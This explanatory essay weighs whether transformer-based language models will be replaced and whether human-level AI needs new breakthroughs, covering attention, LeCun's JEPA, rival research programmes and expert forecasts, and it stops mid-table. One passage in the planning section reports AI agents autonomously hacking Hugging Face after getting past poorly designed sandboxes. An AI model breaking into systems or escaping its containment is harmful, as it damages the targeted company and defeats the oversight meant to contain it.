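# Will today's AI architectures become obsolete, and does human-level AI need a breakthrough?

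## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other AI assistants that have spread since 2022. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design from 2017. Researchers disagree about how long that design will last and whether work along these lines will lead to human-level AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects other kinds of systems to replace LLMs, while others expect steady improvements to current methods to be enough to reach human-level AI. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "breakthrough", "replaced" and "human-level" to mean different things.

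### How a large language model works

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. What the network has learned is stored in these weights, also called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes an image network whose first layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine the edges into faces.

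A network's architecture determines which computations it performs and how information passes between them. Until 2017, the usual architecture for text was the recurrent network, which reads one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and keeps a running summary. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the network can't make full use of chips that work in parallel. It also has to preserve information from early in the text through many steps to use it later. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network without recurrence, built around an operation called attention.

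Attention works like this. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, which gives a relevance score for each. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the lists (large scores would otherwise stall the training), and a function called softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. The output for the token is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. In the paper's notation:

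Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

In "the kettle would not fit on the shelf because it was too tall", the token "it" can take most of its new content from "kettle", however many words lie between them. The original model had a stack of six layers. Each layer ran eight of these computations in parallel, then applied a small ordinary network to each token separately. A mask hides later tokens, so the final output, a probability for every possible next token, depends only on the tokens before it.

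Standard attention compares every token with every other one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as much computation for attention. This is one reason to look for alternatives, including hybrid models, which keep some standard attention layers and replace the rest with kinds that need less computation.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. Pre-training a leading model now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The pre-training task is next-token prediction, in which the network predicts the token that follows a stretch of text and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Doing this well requires knowing grammar and a lot about the world. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data or parameters with largely the same method. It was the main source of progress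 for most of the past decade.

Post-training comes next, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training rewards the good ones, penalises the bad ones, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or that a piece of code runs.

After the main training, a model's weights stay fixed. A user's correction changes only the model's input text, and it is lost at the next session unless other software saves it and feeds it back in. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call such models "frozen". These models lack continual learning, which is lasting learning from new experience after the main training has ended.

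The software around a model matters a great deal. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Developers also build AI agents by running a model in a loop with a browser, a computer to operate and files to use as memory.

### Where a breakthrough could happen

An advance can come in the architecture, the training method or the surrounding system. The transformer was an advance in architecture.

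Developers introduced the first reasoning models in 2024. They kept the existing LLM architecture and changed the training, using reinforcement learning to get the models to write out long intermediate steps before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), reinforcement learning alone raised an existing base model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Changes to the surrounding system can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions; people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's model scored 54.8% at its "high" reasoning setting when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. The same model at the same setting scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The lower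 score therefore did not reflect a limit of the transformer. OpenAI had reported a similar gain in July for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, did the Astra test itself.

The layer in which an advance occurs matters to the forecasts, because only an advance in architecture would make the transformer obsolete. Sceptics of scaling disagree about which layer needs to change. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, some think the structure of LLMs can never represent the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train them. If the second group is right, the fix could leave the transformer in place. A change in one layer may also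 require a change in another. For example, a model that kept updating its weights in use would need a new training method, and perhaps changes to its architecture to support it.

### Three claims that need separating

Three different claims tend to travel together:

1. Something else will replace LLMs as the central component of the most capable systems.
2. LLMs cannot reach human level.
3. Human-level AI is far off.

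A model is an LLM mainly because it is trained on text, while "transformer" is the name of an architecture. A next-token predictor would still be an LLM if it used a different architecture, and a transformer trained on video to steer a robot would not be one. Either can therefore become obsolete while the other remains in use.

None of the three claims implies another, as some invented cases show.

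Whether LLMs will be replaced is a separate question from whether they can reach human level. Suppose that in 2029 a laboratory builds a system, trained on video and simulated action, that does everything an LLM does at a twentieth of the cost. Every competitor would switch to it, and LLMs would disappear from the frontier even though they could also have reached human level at a higher cost. If instead LLMs stall below human level but nothing better or cheaper appears for decades, they would stay at the centre of every leading system for all that time.

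Whether LLMs have a ceiling also does not determine when human-level AI will arrive. LLMs could stall in 2027, a university group could find the missing learning method a year later, and a system built on it could match people by 2030. Or LLMs could have no ceiling, but reaching human level could take more electricity than anyone can supply before 2060.

Whether LLMs will be replaced is also a separate question from how far away human-level AI is. A new kind of system could displace LLMs in 2028 and reach human level two years later. Or LLMs could remain the leading systems, improve a little each year, and not reach human level until 2070.

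Statements on this question are often narrower than they first sound. Transformer quotes LeCun as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Because of the word "just", a person could agree with him and still expect LLMs, plus one new training method, to reach human level within a few years. Transformer also allows that LLMs may get to human level before any of the alternatives is ready, in which case a better approach might exist but arrive too late to affect the date.

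### How large an advance

"It needs a breakthrough" is also vague about size. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three:

- **Business-as-usual research and engineering** is incremental. Their examples include visual reasoning: on part of a spatial test called SPACE, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%.
- **A standard breakthrough** is on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024.
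- **A paradigm shift** reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did.

They expect business as usual to close every remaining gap except continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one.

The scale is rough. Khoja and Hiscott define the sizes by example and give no way to measure them, and assigning a size to a future advance means guessing how hard an unsolved problem will be. Size is also separate from layer. Reasoning models were a standard breakthrough in training, whereas the pretrained transformer combined a new architecture with a new way of training it. The scale is still useful because two researchers can agree that current methods are not enough but hold very different views, if one thinks a single advance like reasoning models is missing and the other is waiting for the next transformer.

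### What counts as human-level

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is too vague to score a forecast against. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The same model had just scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's benchmark, but ARC Prize expressly did not claim that it was AGI. ARC Prize's own standard is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), would date AGI's arrival years earlier,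 because he considers the first LLMs already general, even if they weren't very clever.

All these people could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those that require a full profile of human abilities or efficient learning of new skills. Under economic definitions, the answer was open for lack of evidence about AI replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may be out of date, but the answer still depends on the definition.

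Two definitions show how much the tests can differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Khoja, a co-author, estimates a 50% chance that a model scoring above 95% will be publicly released by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model would need some ability to store long-term memories to reach that threshold, because the other nine abilities add up to only 90%.

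The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, defines AGI differently in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still fall far short of this standard, because they compare it with a well-educated adult, who usually isn't better at tax law than 90% of tax lawyers. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

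The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or roughly 40%, and the date with even odds is later. The two-decade gap between the institute's forecast and Khoja's comes partly from the institute's stricter test and partly from the forecasters, since the institute's are a panel and Khoja is a single co-author of the definition. Separating the two effects would require the same people to forecast both tests.

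Both forecasts have a resolution criterion, a stated rule for judging them right or wrong. Khoja's is a score above 95%, and the institute's is a majority of the panel. A precise rule can still miss what people care about, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues about the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The question includes robotics, where progress lags, and leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. The forecast date could therefore fall years after AI can do most remote jobs, or well before.

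## The view that large language models will soon be replaced

Yann LeCun has made the best-known forecast that LLMs will soon be replaced. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He also has a financial stake in the forecast. He left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the company is building the kind of system he expects to replace LLMs.

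### What LeCun forecast, and for when

At Davos in January 2025, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum published, LeCun gave LLMs a shelf life of "probably three to five years". He said that within five years "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore". AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes his qualification that this meant "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

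LeCun compared LLMs to Broca's area, a small patch of the brain that handles language, and said that thinking happens elsewhere, in the frontal cortex. If he is right, an LLM could survive for decades as the language component of a system in which another part does the thinking.

He wasn't consistent about the limit, though. Later in the same session he said flatly that LLMs are "not going to be with us five years from now". He also said a new paradigm would arrive in three to five years if his own laboratory's plan succeeded on the schedule they hoped for. Predicting that everyone will abandon LLMs is a much bolder claim than hoping one's own research will succeed.

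Newsweek interviewed Yann LeCun in April 2025. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a post about the interview on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, summarises his view that LLMs will be largely obsolete within five years, "except for narrower purposes". In June 2026 he again gave an estimate of five years, this time to Bloomberg.

The outer deadline has moved from January 2030 to April 2030 to June 2031. The Bloomberg interview came seventeen months after Davos, but he still put the outer deadline five years away, when his first deadline was only a little over three and a half years off. None of the deadlines has passed, so the forecast could still be right. But a forecast that always stays five years away can never be proved wrong, so it's fairest to hold him to the first deadline.

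LeCun has more recently repeated the claim without giving a date. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and said he had completed it with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there were still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere and no robots that come close to an eight-year-old, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports.

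LeCun expects human-level AI to come later than the replacement of LLMs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him saying that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to it. He added that AI had turned out harder than expected throughout its 70-year history. He therefore accepts all three claims distinguished in the previous section, but gives a near date only for the first.

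None of his statements includes a test for whether it came true. A reasonable test would be whether, in January 2030, the main model in the leading general-purpose systems is still one trained chiefly to predict tokens. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, if an LLM talks to the user and writes the code while a different model plans, people will disagree about which is the main model.

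### The four missing abilities

LeCun's case starts from four things he considers essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. At Davos in 2025 he said LLMs were "not capable of any of this".

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and he supports this by comparing an LLM's training data with what a child sees. A large LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes per second, so the child has also received about 10¹⁴ bytes.

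The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. Most visual input repeats what the eye saw a moment earlier, whereas text is a compressed record of things people thought worth writing down. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence, though LeCun replies that touch can supply the data. The conclusion also applies only to training on text, and several current models train on images, audio and video as well.

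LeCun also argues that adding video won't help if developers keep the LLM method. Language consists of discrete items, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every token a probability. It can't do the same for every possible video frame, because there are too many. Even for a small colour image, 256 pixels square, the number of possible versions has more than 470,000 digits. He called predicting video in this way "a completely intractable task".

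Progress in video generation has weakened the strong form of that claim. In September 2026, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, released a model that works on text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an autoregressive diffusion transformer, which means that it generates output piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the earlier ones and forming it by removing noise in steps. It produces up to a minute of high-resolution video. Such a model doesn't have to list all possible frames, because it learns to generate one plausible example. LeCun can answer that a model can generate a plausible video of a falling cup without knowing where this particular cup will land, which a robot needs to know. World Labs' demonstrations, which the company chose itself, don't settle that point.

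LeCun's favourite comparison is that a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours. One reply to his November post was that the teenager had 17 years of training beforehand. That makes the 20 hours a weaker measure of how efficiently people learn, but it fits LeCun's view that years of watching the world make the quick learning possible.

His complaint about memory refers to the frozen weights described in the previous section. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises it as the lack of long-term memory across interactions.

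LeCun's objection on reasoning is about how much computation a model uses. A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it does about the same amount of work per token on a hard answer as on an easy one. It can think for longer only by writing more, as reasoning models do. According to Digital Watch's summary, LeCun thinks LLMs can simulate reasoning but lack deep reasoning, though it isn't clear what observation would distinguish the two. In his November post he didn't dispute the mathematics and discussed driving instead, which suggests that his case now rests more on physical understanding than on reasoning.

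By planning, LeCun means predicting what each available action would lead to and choosing on that basis. He told the audience at Brown that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". He still considers LLMs useful products, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).

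Agents built on LLMs have nonetheless carried out long sequences of actions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain the agents) and said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may be right about the safeguards, but the agents still completed the many dependent steps that a break-in requires. Mistakes are easier to recover from in software, because an agent can run a command, read the result and try again. LeCun's point about prediction is stronger for robots, since a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't undo a spill.

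### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also argues mathematically that LLMs must fail on long outputs. He has made this argument since at least 2023 under the slogan "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", where "auto-regressive" means producing each token from the ones before it. The slogan was still on his slides at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land (2025).

Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Suppose too that these errors are independent of one another and that an answer which has gone wrong stays wrong. An answer of n tokens is then right only if all n tokens avoid an error:

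P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time. At 500 tokens, about a page of text, this falls to 0.7%. The decline is exponential, so a somewhat better model only postpones it.

The algebra is sound, and both assumptions are false of real models.

A language model's errors aren't independent of one another. At a 1% error rate, a 500-token answer contains five errors on average. But a model could misunderstand one question in ten, make 50 errors in that answer and make none in the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 1%, and 90% of its answers would be right. Real models are somewhere between this case and one where errors are independent. Most tokens in a sentence are nearly determined by grammar or the preceding text, and the risk is concentrated at a few points where the model chooses an approach or recalls a fact.

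A model can also correct its errors. It can go back and fix a wrong step after reaching a contradiction, or run its code and use the error message to find the bug. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per token, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from 0.7% to about 61%.

Repair slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At that lower rate, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never come out right. To be right 90% of the time at that length, a model could make only one unrepaired error in about 95,000 tokens. LeCun's formula doesn't determine how low the rate of unrepaired errors can go, so it has to be measured. DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on competition mathematics. If its solutions averaged 5,000 tokens, it was making roughly one fatal error per 20,000 tokens, far below the 1% of the usual illustration. Checking only the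 final answer misses flawed derivations that end in the right number, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

The formula also applies to the planners that LeCun proposes instead of LLMs, because any system that builds each prediction on the last will accumulate errors.

### How JEPA predicts, and how a planner would use it

LeCun's alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), doesn't try to predict every detail. As Economist Writing Every Day relays the idea, a person watching a car approach a junction thinks about objects and how they may interact, without picturing every pixel. The movement of each leaf on the trees behind the car is unpredictable and doesn't affect what the car will do.

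Training on video works roughly as follows.

1. Software hides part of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers, its representation.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into a representation too.
4. A network called the predictor takes the representation of the visible part, plus the position of what is missing, and guesses the representation of the hidden part.
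5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the distance between the guess and the second encoder's result.

The system never has to draw the hidden part. An LLM has to assign probabilities to actual tokens, and a video generator has to produce actual pixels, but a JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation.

That freedom creates a problem known as collapse. If the encoders turned every clip into the same numbers, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. In V-JEPA, the version for video, Meta's researchers set the second encoder's weights to a slowly moving average of the first's instead of training them directly, so the two can't easily settle on a constant output together. This works in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the representation keeps the information a later task will need.

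A model like this becomes a world model once its predictor also takes an action as input. LeCun's definition, as Brown University quotes it, is a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that will follow. A planner can then use it to choose actions. For a robot arm that should put a cup on a plate:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image, and a picture of the cup on the plate, into representations.
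2. The planner proposes many short sequences of movements.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out step by step which representation would result.
4. The planner measures how far each result lies from the goal, keeps the best sequences and searches for better ones close to them.
5. The robot carries out the first movement, takes a new image and starts again.

In a conversation published in the journal Daedalus, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss applying the same procedure to science. Given a model that predicts the properties of chemical compounds, a program can search for changes that would give a compound a desired property.

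LeCun also claims that this design is safer. He told Newsweek that with such systems "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". A designer could add "keep clear of people" to the planner's cost function as a fixed term that no prompt can remove. That would be a real difference from an LLM, whose good behaviour comes from training. But the planner only minimises the cost it predicts, so the term doesn't guarantee safety if the model fails to predict that a robot arm will hit someone, or if the term measures the wrong thing.

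### What the approach has shown so far

The fullest published test is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's group at Meta. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to train a predictor that takes actions as input. They used the resulting system to control robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with goals given as images.

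The system succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, and in 65% of attempts with a box. Octo, a robot model that had learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The system needed about 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a planner built on Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, needed about four minutes. This difference in speed supports LeCun's argument fairly directly, because the system saves computation by not generating pixels.

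These tasks were simple, however, and the researchers supplied intermediate goal images for the longer ones. They also reported that the system was sensitive to the camera's position and that its prediction errors accumulated over longer plans. Replanning after each movement limits those errors, much as self-correction limits an LLM's. A robot that places a cup correctly four times out of five is a promising research result, but it is still far from being a household helper.

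The evidence on physical understanding is more direct. Psychologists test infants by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to V-JEPA, measuring the model's prediction error instead of staring time. On IntPhys, a benchmark that pairs possible with impossible videos, V-JEPA's error was larger for the impossible video 98% of the time. LLMs that accept video and a model that predicts pixels did little better than guessing. This is probably the best evidence that predicting in an abstract representation teaches a network some physics.

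*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then made the test harder. Its scenes, made in a game engine, have more varied objects, lighting and camera movement. They test four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. People scored close to 100%, while most models scored around 50%, about what guessing would give. So the earlier success did not extend to a general grasp of physics that holds up in complicated scenes. The comparison, from June 2025, predates all the leading models of 2026, so it can't show how far those still fall short.

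AMI Labs has given outsiders little to judge. The company raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University, and has a partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate the complexity of running medical services. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's summary of a TechCrunch report, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun had left Meta less than a year earlier, so this is no sign of failure. But the case for replacement by 2030 still relies on research from Meta, and a new kind of system would have to go from placing cups to being central to the leading AI products in a little over three years.

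JEPA would also replace less than the word "architecture" in its name suggests. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, and so is World Labs' Atlas. LeCun wants to change what the network predicts, what data it learns from and how a system uses the predictions.

### Other proposed successors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks need to be supplemented with symbols, meaning explicit variables, rules and stored facts like those in ordinary computer programs. He calls for neurosymbolic systems, which combine the two.

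An example from Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) shows why. If a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, the last digit is always 0. The connections to the last output therefore never learn to produce a 1, and the network gets odd numbers wrong. A person sees the rule "output equals input" and applies it to any number, because the rule contains a variable that can stand for anything. Marcus argues that larger networks have the same weakness in less visible forms and will keep failing on cases unlike their training data.

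Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry gave this view good support in 2024. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, a symbolic program derived everything that followed from them, and together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But a year later, LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine. Marcus can point out that many current assistants write and run code, which is symbolic. If that counts, part of his proposal has already come true, although the LLM is still the main component and uses code as a tool.

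François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks that ARC Prize now runs, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a high score earned through vast training data shows little intelligence. He proposes program search, in which a system takes a few examples of inputs and outputs and looks for a short program that turns each input into its output. The system can test each candidate program exactly, and three examples may be enough to find the right one.

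Program search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ possible programs ten steps long, too many to try. Chollet proposes using a neural network to guide the search by judging which partial programs look promising, and in 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on this. The method suits problems where a program can check the answer. It's less obvious how to search for a program that comforts a friend or runs a negotiation. LLM coding agents also do a kind of guided program search when they write a program, test it and revise it.

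Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that an intelligent agent has to learn what happens when it acts, while LLMs learn what people would say. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes agents that act in the world and learn continually from one long stream of experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as a heart rate or an exam score. Such an agent could find strategies that no human has written down, as programs for the board game Go did by playing against themselves.

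LLMs are already trained with reinforcement learning in post-training, so they are closer to Sutton's agent than they were in 2022. But they still practice on tasks that developers prepared, and they stop learning when training ends. Sutton also wants to skip pre-training on human text, which is harder to defend. A system that starts from nothing has to find its first successes by chance, and pre-training lets it skip most of that stage.

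The critics agree that LLMs are not enough, but they disagree about what should replace them. Marcus wants designers to build in rules and structure, while Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. LeCun expects most learning to come from watching, with only a minor role for reinforcement learning, which Sutton considers central. At most one of them can be right about the main ingredient of the next paradigm. A forecast that LLMs will be replaced by a fixed date can be right only if one of these programmes, or one that nobody has proposed yet, overtakes them by then. Meanwhile, LLMs are improving, and their developers are borrowing ideas from all three programmes.

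## The view that a few breakthroughs are still missing

Other researchers would keep the LLM but think it needs one or more advances. Several have led work at the laboratories that build the leading models. Most think continual learning is at least part of what is missing, but they disagree about how large the advance has to be. Their estimates for when human-level AI will arrive range from 2028 to the mid-2040s.

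### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. He complained that the rating never improved. If he rewrote a few paragraphs himself, the model would start making good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost everything it had picked up. A human editor who started at the same level would have kept improving for months.

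Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He thinks longer prompts and saved summaries have the same weakness, except in fields like programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is already text.

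Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He gives the same odds that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as quickly and naturally as a person. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect the tax-filing agent by the end of 2026. He thought that was too soon, partly because even simple ideas take a long time to get working. For example, two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind it, training a model on problems with checkable answers, looks obvious in hindsight.

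Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap is one of degree. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning can let a model do the same. Current models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. When coding agents failed at tasks that take a person three hours, he thought they were usually just confused.

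An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also replied, giving even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about most of the obstacles, but he expected AI to be automating AI research by then, so that an advance that would otherwise have taken until 2032 would arrive within the year. Their forecasts therefore differ by four years mainly because they disagree about how much AI will speed up research.

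### How many advances, and how large

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the podcast Big Technology in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. His examples were continual learning, better memory, and context windows that keep only the important information. But in another interview that year, quoted in the newsletter The AI Corner, he said he couldn't imagine finding out in a couple of years that the current approach had been a dead end.

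Hassabis is less clear about how big these breakthroughs would be. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* reports him asking for "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs", which would be a paradigm shift on Khoja and Hiscott's scale. His phrase in The AI Corner's interview, "one or 2 things missing", could mean something far smaller.

His dates vary as well. He gave Axios a range of five to ten years. According to the wiki Aperture, he told the newsletter The Rundown in May 2026 that AGI was on course for 2030, give or take a year. Stellar Moments, summarising a Bloomberg interview, reports that he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The Bloomberg forecast leaves an even chance that AGI comes after 2030, possibly much later, while the Rundown forecast leaves very little chance that it comes after 2031.

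Hassabis also has a demanding definition of human-level AI, which requires every cognitive ability that people have, including scientific creativity. One of his tests is whether a system trained only on the physics of 1901 could come up with what Einstein published in 1905. Another is whether an AI could invent a game as good as Go, not just play Go well. A model that remembered everything its users taught it could still fail both tests, so continual learning alone wouldn't meet his definition.

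In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that "there is another new architecture to find", as large a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017). Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and reads the bet as an admission that AGI needs a breakthrough. But the words he quotes don't mention AGI, and Altman gave no date. Someone can expect a much better architecture and still think the transformer would reach AGI without it. In terms of the three claims in the first section, Altman was predicting a replacement for the transformer, while Marcus took him to be conceding that LLMs have a ceiling.

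Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He thinks models generalise much worse than people, needing far more examples to learn something and then failing on tasks close to the ones they have mastered. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. He wouldn't describe his own idea for a solution, so outsiders can't judge how big a step it is.

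Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He listed several problems, including continual learning and computer use, and thought they could all be solved with enough work. Khoja and Hiscott opened their essay with his forecast as a contrast to their own. His forecast rests on slow engineering as much as on missing breakthroughs, and it doesn't depend on a single great discovery.

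Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and believed that, on a large scale, it was the last missing piece. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He has since changed his mind, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an August article in the Chinese technology press. In his view, reinforcement learning made models better at the tasks researchers had defined, but when a model failed at something new, people still had to collect examples and retrain it. He now thinks the ability to learn after release has to be part of the architecture. He and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini, have founded Core Automation to build such a system, so they have a commercial interest in this view. They don't think the system requires giving up the transformer entirely.

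Sutskever, Karpathy, Patel and Altman made these statements before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and any of them may think differently now.

### An audit of ten abilities

Most of these people name a few missing abilities without checking the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues checked ten, using the definition of AGI described in the first section. The colleagues include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who have often disagreed about deep learning. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's minds two each, and planning and adaptation one each. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the sample tasks and the best tests available at the time.

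The last column gives Khoja and Hiscott's view of what it would take to close each gap.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Not discussed |
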